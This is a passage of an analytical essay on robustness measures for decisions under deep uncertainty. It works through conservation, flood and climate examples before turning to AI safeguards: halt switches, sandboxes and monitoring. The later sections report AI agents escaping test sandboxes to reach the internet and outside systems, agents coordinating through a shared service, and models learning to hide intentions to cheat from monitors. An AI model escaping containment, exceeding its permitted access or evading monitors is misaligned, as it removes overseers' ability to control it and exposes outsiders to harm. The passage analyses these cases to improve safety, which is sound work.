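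In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich finds this absurd because, he says, the model treats unknown unknowns exactly like known ones. He argues that if someone can reliably estimate how often a threat occurs, what it costs and how likely people are to detect it, it is not an unknown unknown. He compares the method to catching a red koala by catching any koala and painting it red.

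The objection goes too far, because people can know roughly how often a class of events occurs without being able to describe the next one. Publishers, for example, know that some of next year's books will sell far better than expected. But Sniedovich is right that Wintle and colleagues set no standard for how good the estimates must be, so a manager could enter almost any figure.

How much this matters depends on the estimate. In the insect example, surveillance deserves the whole budget only if p₂ − p₁ is more than 0.05/f. Since p₂ is at most about 0.05, f would have to be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. An error in f therefore could not change the conclusion, but an error in p₂ could. If surveillance were 60 percentage points better at detecting unforeseen threats, it would deserve the whole budget once f exceeded about 0.08. The result depends most on how well surveillance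 works against threats that nobody has described, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

A later study was much less favourable to surveillance. In *Quantifying the value of monitoring species in multi‐species, multi‐threat systems*, Bal, Tulloch and colleagues (2018) found that surveillance generally provides "far lower benefits" than targeted monitoring when money is limited. They used value-of-information analysis, which measures how much better a manager's decision is likely to turn out with new data than without it. Monitoring is worth two species if it lets a manager save two more, and nothing if the manager would save the same number anyway.

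One case in *The Manager's Dilemma* (Bal and Rhodes, 2018) is the Pilbara, a large arid region of Western Australia, where three mammals (the greater bilby, the northern quoll and the pale field-rat) were declining and the two threats were frequent fires and overgrazing. The manager could not afford to deal with both threats and could monitor at most two species. Surveillance did not improve the decision. The most useful plan was to reduce grazing as an experiment and watch what happened to the bilby.

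This is good evidence about known threats but little evidence about unknown ones. Bal and colleagues included two threats, so their analysis could not count the benefit of surveillance revealing a third. A safety analysis that covers only listed hazards undervalues G in the same way.

The result weakens Wintle and colleagues' case. In their insect example, surveillance was worth buying mainly because it helped with known threats. If surveillance helps as little with those threats as it did in the Pilbara, q₂ is 0, and its only remaining benefit is the 0.05 colonies it might save from unforeseen disasters.

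Real discoveries can be worth far more than that. Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *How monitoring matters for nature conservation*, acknowledge that in formal studies, money spent on monitoring has rarely produced better results than money spent directly on conservation. But they also note that routine measurements of the atmosphere unexpectedly revealed the ozone hole, and that Rachel Carson used birdwatchers' notes to link the pesticide DDT to falling bird numbers. Helmstedt and colleagues chose these important cases because they were successes. The cases show that p₂ is sometimes above 0, but estimating how large it usually is would also require a count of the programmes that watched for decades and found nothing unexpected.

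### How much must the generic safeguard block?

The company has the same gap in its evidence. Let g be the share of unlisted incidents that G blocks, which the example has so far mostly set at 0.6. With r at 0.10, the expected yearly losses are

- with T: 1 + 100x
- with G: 4 + 100(1 − g)x

As before, G has the lower expected loss if it blocks more than 0.03 unlisted incidents a year, that is, if x is above 0.03/g. T meets the company's limit of 10 a year for any x up to 0.09.

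| g | G has the lower expected loss if x is above | G meets the limit for x up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.067 |
| 0 | never | 0.06 |

The two safeguards are equal at one unlisted incident every twenty years if g = 0.6, but at nearly one every three years if g = 0.1. If x were as high as 0.40, as the record of rockets and reactors might suggest, G would be better even if it blocked only 8% of unlisted incidents.

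The table also affects the best info-gap argument for G, which was that when r is known, G meets the limit whenever T does. This is true only if g is at least one third. When g is smaller, T can still meet the limit with more unlisted incidents than G can, even though T blocks none of them, because T loses less from listed incidents.

Being cautious about g does not favor choosing G. A team that knows nothing about g and judges each safeguard by its worst case has to assume that g is 0, and G then loses 3 a year more than T whatever the value of x. Considering the worst case for x can lead the team to choose G only if it has already settled on a reasonably high value of g. A probabilist would average the possible values of g. If 0.1 and 0.6 are equally likely, the average is 0.35 and the threshold for x is about 0.086. But this assumes that g does not depend on x. If the systems with the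 most unlisted incidents are also those whose incidents most often get past G, the threshold is higher.

So the team needs evidence about g. It can take an old hazard list, find the later incidents caused by hazards missing from it, and work out how many of them a safeguard like G stopped or would have stopped. Wintle and colleagues suggest something similar for disease surveillance, using past outbreaks of new diseases to estimate how quickly surveillance at a given level of spending detects one. The number of cases is small, however, which makes the estimate imprecise. If G would have stopped three incidents out of eight, the best estimate of g is about 0.38, but the data are compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.75. The team could pool its record with those of other companies that run similar systems, though G might work differently in some of them.

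Engineers can also study the routes by which harm occurs. If almost every serious accident in an industry has involved a release of pressure, whatever the initial cause, a device that controls pressure probably has a high g. The estimate of g should be lower if one event could both cause the release and disable the device.

Finally, the company can have one group design and adjust G using half the hazard list, and another group test it against the hidden half. Outsiders can add hazards of their own. A safeguard that works only against the hazards its designers saw will do badly, and the company will find out before an accident. The success rate is probably still too optimistic, because a hazard an outsider can think of in a week is likely to be more ordinary than one that everybody has missed for years.

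## Whether different measures of robustness recommend the same option

Even with a good estimate of g, the company would have to choose a measure of robustness, and its ranking of T and G has already reversed when the measure, the range of futures or the loss limit changed. If real decisions are this sensitive, calling a safeguard robust does little to justify it, because another analyst could pick a different measure and call the rival safeguard robust. If the measures usually agree, nobody has to defend choosing one over another. Several groups of researchers have applied more than one measure to the same problem to test whether the measures agree.

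### Robust Decision Making and info-gap on one climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used robust decision-making and info-gap theory to compare greenhouse gas emissions paths when the climate may have a dangerous threshold at an unknown level. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* gives some details from a 2011 draft. The study compared four strategies over 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities. In its model, a major Atlantic current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed the threshold.

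Robust decision-making and info-gap theory led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations", although they take the steps of the analysis in a different order and treat gains and losses differently. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covered only four strategies, which left little room for disagreement. Both methods also used the same model and the same futures, so a mistake in the model or the futures would have affected both results. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, so analysts have some discretion in deciding what each method recommends. Sniedovich objected that choosing the most robust option had always been the rule in info-gap theory. He added that with only 2,662 futures, the team could have checked every strategy in all of them instead of working outwards from one estimate.

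Other comparisons have found less agreement. A 2016 study by Roach and colleagues, described in *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018), compared info-gap robustness with the share of futures in which a plan performs acceptably. It found that the choice of measure could greatly affect the trade-offs that decision-makers faced. There are also mathematical reasons to expect some disagreement. Troffaes and Gosling proved that info-gap and worst-case choices coincide under certain conditions, but *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) presents a problem in which a satisficing rule allows only one choice, and that choice is not the best worst-case choice at any level of uncertainty.

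### Why measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues break the calculation of robustness into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to score each result by its actual value, by regret, or as a pass or fail. The analyst then chooses which futures to count, whether all of them, only the worst, or some selection. Finally, if more than one future counts, the analyst combines the scores, usually by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

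An invented example shows how much these steps matter. A town is choosing between three flood defences and considers four futures. The table gives the total cost of each defence in each future, including flood damage, in millions. The town would like to keep the total cost to no more than 10 million.

| Defence | Dry | Mild | Wet | Extreme | Worst cost | Average cost | Largest regret | Futures within 10 |
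|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 11.75 | 9 | 0 |
| Low wall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 14.25 | 17 | 3 |
| Warning system | 2 | 2 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 8.75 | 7 | 2 |

The high wall is best under maximin. The low wall is best when we count the futures in which each defence stays within the limit. It is also best in an info-gap analysis that starts from the mild future, because only the low wall stays within the limit of 10 in the futures on either side of that one. The warning system is best on both the average and minimax regret. An advocate of any of the three defences could therefore truthfully call that defence the most robust.

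As with T and G, the range and the limit matter. If the town raises the limit to 13, for example, only the high wall passes in all four futures.

Some measures of robustness consider only how much an option's results vary between futures. The cost of a fourth plan that cost 14 in every future would not vary, so such a measure would prefer it to the high wall, which costs less in every future. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that another one beats in every future. A measure of variation is therefore unsafe unless the analyst combines it with a measure of how good the results are.

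### How often they disagree in practice

McPhail and colleagues applied ten measures to three water problems. For Adelaide in Australia, they ranked 72 plans for increasing the water supply over 125 futures. For Lake Como in Italy, they ranked 19 policies for releasing water over 28 futures, once by flood protection and once by irrigation. The third problem was the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. For each two measures, they calculated how often both put a pair of plans in the same order. Some of the results were:

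| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

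Peakedness describes the shape of the spread of a plan's results, not whether they are good. Two random rankings would put a pair of plans in the same order about half the time, so peakedness is close to useless as a guide to how plans rank by their average. For Adelaide, it gives nearly the opposite ranking.

The first three rows are much more reassuring. Although *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that maximin and minimax regret yield the same choice only in special cases, they usually ranked plans similarly in these rows. The exception is Adelaide, where many plans failed completely in their worst future. Maximin gave all of these plans the same score, while the other measures could still distinguish between them.

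Two measures can order most pairs of options the same way and still disagree about which option is best. Adelaide's 72 plans make 2,556 pairs, so measures that agree on 95% of them still order about 128 differently. The comparison also scored one aim at a time, which probably made agreement more likely. For example, a policy that keeps Lake Como lower should protect better against floods in nearly every future, so most measures will rank it higher. Measures are more likely to disagree about safeguards that fail under different conditions, as T and G do.

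The figures also leave out the two measures that matter most for this question: the share of futures in which a plan passes, which RDM analysts often use, and info-gap robustness. McPhail and colleagues excluded info-gap because it is a local measure and because they took it to assume that every uncertainty grows at the same rate. Ben-Haim's theory does not require that assumption, as the company's choice of w shows.

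A study of the Research Triangle in North Carolina did include pass-or-fail measures, and found more disagreement. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), by Herman, Reed and colleagues, varied how analysts generate plans, sample futures, measure robustness and identify the important uncertainties. These choices led to "substantially different planning alternatives". According to McPhail and colleagues, the study compared two measures based on regret with two based on a requirement, and the regret measures tended to agree with each other.

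*Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) compared ways of using biomass across 1,000 scenarios, with criteria that included average regret, largest regret and the number of scenarios in which a strategy was best. The ranking of the strategies depended heavily on the criterion, but using biomass for fuels and chemicals came first on every criterion except the 90th percentile of regret, where it came second. Someone can therefore recommend that strategy without deciding which criterion is right, though the result still depends on the 1,000 scenarios.

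### Options that are never the best

Analysts can also miss a robust option because of how they search. Many find the best plan for each future and then test those plans in all the others. Suppose the town could also restore a wetland upstream, at a total cost of 6 in the dry and mild futures, 10 in the wet one and 14 in the extreme one. The wetland is not the cheapest defence in any future, so analysts who search this way would never find it. Yet its largest regret is 4, the lowest of the four defences. It ties with the low wall for the number of futures within the limit, and is a close second on both average and worst cost.

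The alternative is to search directly for plans that score well on the chosen measure. Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, compared the two approaches on Lake Como and on a proposed dam in northern Australia, using six measures and two sets of futures, one narrow and one wide. The choice of approach could make a significant difference when the futures varied widely, but how much depended on the measure. Herman and colleagues recommend searching for plans rather than specifying them in advance.

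The choice of futures seems to affect robustness scores more than rankings, at least in some cases. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which changing the set of futures substantially changed the options' robustness scores but left their ranking fairly stable. They also cite a 2021 study in which a few extreme futures could push the search towards costly or risky plans. A safety team that includes a catastrophe among its futures should therefore check how much its recommendation depends on that one case.

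### Zero emissions by 2050, or thirty years later

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) used one model and found that more robust strategies spend more on cutting emissions early. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 100 models in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built the models by combining published versions of four components: social and economic trends, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They then found the best policy for each model and tested every policy in all 100 models.

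Minimax regret selected a policy that reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The policy with the lowest average regret was nearly identical up to that year, but took several decades longer to start removing more carbon dioxide than the world emits. A government's choice between these two measures therefore hardly affects its decisions for the next few years.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare across all 100 models, weighted equally, which reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later. They attribute the difference to aversion to regret, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because average regret and average cost rank options in the same order. Average regret is average cost minus an amount that is the same for every option (6.5 in the flood example). *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*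 makes the same point about expected regret and expected cost.

Something else must have contributed to the thirty-year gap. Rennels and colleagues optimised the policy with the highest average welfare separately, so it was not one of the 100 candidates. A difference in how they scaled welfare and regret could also have contributed. Either way, the gap is weak evidence that regret and expected value recommend different policies.

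It is clearer why minimax regret favours early cuts. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much for the model that turned out to be true, the largest regret was about fifteen times as high, and the average regret about four times as high, as when it emitted that much too little. The highest regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and experts disagree about whether it does. A government that excluded those models as implausible might get a different policy from minimax regret.

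### What a claim of robustness should include

A team that calls a safeguard robust in a safety case should state the measure of robustness, the range of conditions, the performance requirement and the other options it considered. It should also show whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes to each of these. In the flood example, the town could report that the wetland has the smallest maximum regret over the four futures, but that the warning system would have the smallest if the extreme flood were impossible. Readers would then know to ask how credible the extreme flood is.

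McPhail and colleagues suggest using a pass-or-fail score for a problem with a hard limit, such as a city that must not run out of water, and a regret measure when people worry about overspending on protection they may not need. They also suggest giving the worst futures more weight when a failure would be more serious.

Counting the futures in which a defence passes may seem natural for safety cases, which usually have a hard limit, but it treats the low wall's cost of 30 in the extreme flood as no worse than a cost of 11. Herman and colleagues recommend a measure that combines several requirements, worked out carefully with the people affected. For example, the town might accept a cost of up to 10 in ordinary futures and up to 15 in an extreme flood. Only the wetland meets both. The town should set its requirements before it sees the results, because almost any of the defences could win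 if the requirements were written to suit it.

The range of uncertainty needs to be chosen as carefully as the measure of robustness. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* argues that modellers cannot explore all the uncertainty in a large system, so they should define the limits of a study and claim robust findings only within them. Its calculations show that if a team varies 15 independent quantities, each by up to two standard deviations (about 95% of its possible values), there is about an even chance that at least one will fall outside its range. With 250 quantities, the same is true at three standard deviations.

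Agreement between measures does not reduce this risk, because the measures all use the same ranges and leave out the same unlisted hazards. It does remove one source of dispute. If a safeguard comes first or close to first on every reasonable measure, a critic has to challenge the model or the futures instead of the choice of measure. If the measures disagree, the team has to explain why its own measure suits the decision, and a regulator who would accept less risk can reasonably reject the explanation.

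## How far the frameworks support generic safeguards for AI

An AI company could report its measure of robustness, its range of conditions, its performance requirement and the rival options, and still fail to justify a halt switch. Unlike a flood held back by a sea wall, an AI system may respond to the measures meant to contain it. Several writers have still argued for robust methods in AI policy. In 2026, the leading developers learned a good deal about how generic safeguards fail.

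### Who makes the argument

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, appeals directly to RDM to criticize safety policies in which developers promise to take extra precautions, or to withhold release, once a model reaches certain capabilities. Mengesha argues that these policies assume prevention will succeed, although even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex society.

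The policies also sort their triggers by type of hazard. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or responses for incidents that involve two types at once, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. Mengesha also finds none for incidents whose severity is unclear, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but cannot improve itself.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

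The registry is closer to RDM in outlook than in procedure, because filing plans does not involve scoring them against one another. Its library would also be another list of hazards. But some of the filed actions might not depend on the scenario. A cloud provider that has practised cutting off a customer's computing power can do so whatever the customer's AI system has done. If the same action appeared in 40 of 50 plans, it would be a good candidate for a generic safeguard, though someone would still have to argue that it would work in a case outside the library.

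Mengesha concedes that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, and claims only that extra effort may now do more good elsewhere. That depends on how often prevention fails, so this argument for robustness also relies on a rough probability of failure.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give similar advice based on the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as financial markets. They describe AI policy as a problem of deep uncertainty, because regulators may understand a system's effects only when it is too late to intervene. In such cases the argument for strong action can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders does the most good before a disease has spread, when people know least about it.

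Kolt and colleagues also want rules that adapt to new information, an idea they take from climate and environmental policy. They observe that existing AI frameworks provide for revision without specifying what information would prompt it. A planner who uses adaptive pathways would consider such a framework incomplete, because that method requires planners to specify which signs to watch for. Kolt and colleagues are more tolerant of the omission, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits.

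RAND published three works in 2026 that are similar in spirit to RDM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence "regardless of the course it takes". They model their strategy on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is less generic than the quoted phrase implies, because it focuses on conflict between states and on rivals' military use of AI.

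*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson compares four futures between abundance and catastrophe and argues that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily. All four assume large benefits from AI and differ in how much harm it does. An analyst using robust decision-making would also vary the cost of resilience and search for futures in which it wasted money.

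Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise officials to prepare for a range of AI futures, as defence planners prepare for contingencies whose probabilities they dispute. They add that plans for difficult scenarios often serve well in easier ones. This resembles the bridging premise, that robustness to foreseen conditions protects against unforeseen ones, but it is a safer claim because it only extends from harder cases to easier ones. It may not cover an unlisted hazard, which could be harder than anything in the plan.

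None of these works sets out to apply RDM or info-gap analysis to a particular AI safeguard. They recommend a way of thinking, and a company could accept it and still not know whether to spend its next million on a better sandbox or a faster halt switch.

### What developers have put in place

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, reviewers assess the model and its safeguards.

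During research, OpenAI adds two barriers to the sandbox. A virtual machine separates a model's work from the underlying computer, and a further boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies on containment at this stage mainly because alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm by itself. Research models also haven't finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than at public release, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person examines individually.

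Containment is therefore a safeguard for the stage before employees use a model for real work. After that, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk and then relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring.

Control Room, the central halting system, acts on the computers that run the models. 日本時事新聞 explains that it therefore works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. The 35 seconds come from a stored permission check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten them.

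According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company tightened its controls because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk framework. Both are listed hazards, but OpenAI responded with measures that also cover other hazards, as the American nuclear regulator did after Fukushima.

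*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announces that Anthropic, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's voluntary steps as a start on principles he wants in legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their successors without human direction. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

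A waiting period is generic because staff can use the time to look for any kind of problem. It helps only if the problem appears within 14 days and staff recognise it.

European law gives developers less reason to prepare for unlisted hazards. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", a definition that Kolt and colleagues criticise for largely ignoring unpredictable risks. Developers can meet the Act's duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, so any safety margin they kept for that purpose would mainly cover mistakes about foreseeable harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with models under the Act, applies to released models and in some cases to internal ones. It may not cover a model still in research, the stage at which OpenAI's 2026 incidents began.

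Robust methods can support a generic safeguard when it acts on a consequence that many hazards share, no single cause defeats both it and the other safeguards, the AI system does not adapt to it, and the company can afford it.

### Stopping a model whatever it is doing

Halting comes closest to meeting the condition about shared consequences, because a model that produces no output cannot start any further action, whatever was wrong with it. Pausing access works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and paused access. They then built new tests and added closer monitoring before restoring some access. The pause was a generic measure that limited the harm from an unlisted hazard until OpenAI could design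 targeted ones, but it depended on someone noticing the failures.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much safeguards depend on a fast response. An agent in training got through a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

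These times are enough for a small info-gap analysis of a halt switch. Suppose a team judges that an agent loose on the internet could do unacceptable harm after 60 minutes. The team's best estimate is that detection takes 12 minutes, a person needs 3 minutes to decide, and the switch takes 35 seconds. If detection takes h minutes longer than estimated, the agent is loose for 12 + h + 3.6 minutes. The safeguards therefore stop it in time as long as h is no more than about 44, so their robustness is about 44 minutes. If stopping the agent took two and a half hours after the alert, the safeguards would fail even if the detection estimate were exactly right, and their robustness would be 0.

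This calculation, like the test of a relief valve, needs no list of causes. It applies equally to an agent looking for a hint for its task, a hijacked agent and an agent with a fault nobody has imagined.

The 60-minute figure is the weak point. An unlisted hazard might do its damage in five minutes, and then both arrangements would fail, even if the switch took no time instead of 35 seconds. The team no longer needs to know what would cause the harm, but it still needs to know how fast the harm would happen. That is progress, since the team can study how fast an agent could copy files or send messages, but the figure is still a judgement about events that nobody has described.

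Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its products. The paper identifies three timing problems with the claim that the company could take the agent down. Time passes between detection and response, the agent's capabilities may grow while the claim is in force, and some of its code is already in robots that customers have bought.

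A halt switch also stops only the copies connected to it. OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research workload that runs a model. A large model in public use may run in data centres around the world, which are designed to keep working when any one part fails. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that a company may not control all of these data centres. American politicians have proposed several laws requiring kill switches, and California's governor has ordered officials to check regularly that such a switch works. Because the automatic stop failed in September, regular checks may be more useful than a legal duty to have a switch.

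### When one mistake defeats several safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August investigation that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

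Isolation failed as a generic safeguard in this case because the agents' environments shared an internal service. The agents used it to reach one another's environments and the internet, which OpenAI had assumed they could not do.

The same belief had weakened other protections. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure their full ability to do harm. This is sensible in a sealed environment, but if the environment leaks, outsiders are exposed to a model with reduced safeguards.

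*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reviews four cases with a similar pattern, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One false statement, that nothing outside was real, therefore undermined two protections. The environment was not sealed, and the models had been given a reason to ignore their usual limits.

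A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a mistake can matter. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1% of tests, a monitor misses 10% of escapes, and a model's own training fails to restrain it in 10% of the remaining cases. If these failures are independent, one test in 10,000 harms an outsider. Now suppose that in one test in 500, staff wrongly believe the environment is sealed, and all three protections fail as a result. The rate rises to about 21 in 10,000. A monitor that missed only 1% of escapes would lower it only to about 20 in 10,000, so the company would do better to check its beliefs about the environment.

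AI systems may be especially prone to common-cause failures. Kolt and colleagues point out that many applications rely on the same few models, so a defect in one model can appear in every application that uses it. An attack that works on one model may also work on others of similar design. If a company monitors a model with a closely related one, both may have the same blind spot.

OpenAI's changes address part of this problem. After the September incident, it added blocks at two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. It had already concluded from the Hugging Face incident that containment alone could not hold highly capable models, and it now monitors nearly all use of its frontier models. The September incident gives some support to this approach, since the monitoring worked when the filter did not. It is also a warning, because the automatic stop failed the same day, possibly for an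 unrelated reason.

These incidents are poor evidence for g, the share of unlisted incidents that isolation blocks in the company example. Estimating g would also require counting the times isolation held, and these cases were unusually hard because the developers were testing systems for skill at breaking into computers. The incidents do show that a sandbox depends on assumptions even though it needs no list of hazards.

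### Systems that respond to their safeguards

Robust decision-making tests every plan against the same set of futures. This works well for floods and population growth, which depend little on the plan, but less well for AI agents, whose behavior may depend on the safeguard.

Suppose a sandbox has three possible ways out and a company blocks two of them. If an analyst assumes that an agent will try only one route, and includes one future for each route, the sandbox holds in two of the three futures. But an agent that tries the routes in turn gets out in every future, and the two blocks only delay it briefly. The share of futures in which the sandbox holds falls from 67% to 0, although the sandbox has not changed.

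Info-gap theory has the same difficulty. The simplest proxy theorem linking robustness to the chance of success requires the same sets of possible conditions for every option, but if an agent reacts to the safeguard, those sets differ from one safeguard to another. The company can then no longer argue that the stronger of two barriers survives everything the weaker one survives, because the agent may respond to the stronger barrier by trying something else.

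An agent can respond this way without a plan. If a route past a safeguard helps a model complete its task during reinforcement learning, the reward makes the model more likely to use it again. The agent in the September incident was working on a training task that involved searching, and an outside chatbot was a source of answers.

Large numbers have a similar effect. An agent with one chance in 10,000 of finding a gap will probably never find it. If 10,000 such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. If the agents can share messages, as they did in July, they can all use a gap that one of them finds. An analyst who rated the sandbox by its performance against one agent would have badly overestimated it.

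An analyst can replace Nature with the agent in Wald's maximin and let it choose its best response to each safeguard. But the analyst has to list the possible responses, and a capable agent may find one that isn't on the list, so the analysis can still miss unidentified hazards.

Letting other AI systems do the searching is a partial answer. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through the boundaries of its research environment. These models can find routes that no engineer would have listed, and they respond to each repair. If they fail to get out, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than a high score over a fixed set of futures. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards will hold against the next model, which may be more capable than any of the attackers.

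Models may also adapt to monitoring. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Punishing such statements in training might teach the model to leave them out and keep cheating. Barrett and colleagues add that an attack on the assurance process can lead to harm. A safety case that relies on logs and test results should therefore address whether the model could have influenced them.

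### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Whether this cost is justified depends on the harm that monitoring prevents. Suppose a developer spends 100 million a year on running models, so monitoring costs 20 million, and it halves the chance of an incident that would cost 2 billion. Monitoring then pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an incident without it is above 2%.

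That calculation counts everyone's losses. If the developer itself would bear only a tenth of the damage, monitoring is worth the money to the developer only when the chance is above 20%. Mengesha points out more generally that robustness is a public good. It benefits many people, but the burden falls on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity, so companies will provide too little of it. A robustness analysis can therefore identify a good safeguard without giving any company a reason to buy it.

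The burden of delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an earlier two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project calls Anthropic's steps good but insufficient in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Its forecasters estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. They believe making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China.

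Both sides could accept the same RDM table and still disagree, because people hold firm and opposite views about which futures are plausible. A short pause has low regret in futures where alignment is fairly easy, and high regret in futures where it takes a decade. A long pause by one company has high regret if a less careful rival takes the lead.

### Low risk that depends on limited ability

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

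If a sandbox has held only because the model inside lacks the ability to escape, a good safety record is weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as a weak lock does as well as a strong one against someone who cannot pick locks. An analyst who varies many conditions but holds the model's capability at its present level will attribute to the sandbox safety that comes from the model's limitations and disappears when a more capable model arrives.

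Analysts can address this by treating capability as one of the uncertain quantities and reporting the level at which each safeguard stops meeting the requirement. Nobody can measure that level precisely, and the tests would have to use models at least as capable as the one being assessed. With even a rough estimate, a company would know when to stop relying on an old analysis. Without one, it should assume that its existing safety case does not cover any new model.

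### Two wordings of a safety-case claim

A developer could use the halt-switch example to support a claim like this:

> If a model on our research computers misbehaves for any reason, we can stop its output within 35 seconds of deciding to. Harm stays within our limit if monitors raise an alert within 56 minutes, staff decide to stop the model within 3 more minutes, and serious harm takes at least an hour. This holds while every running copy is connected to the halt system and no model can interfere with that system or with the monitors. The claim no longer applies once we begin training a more capable model.

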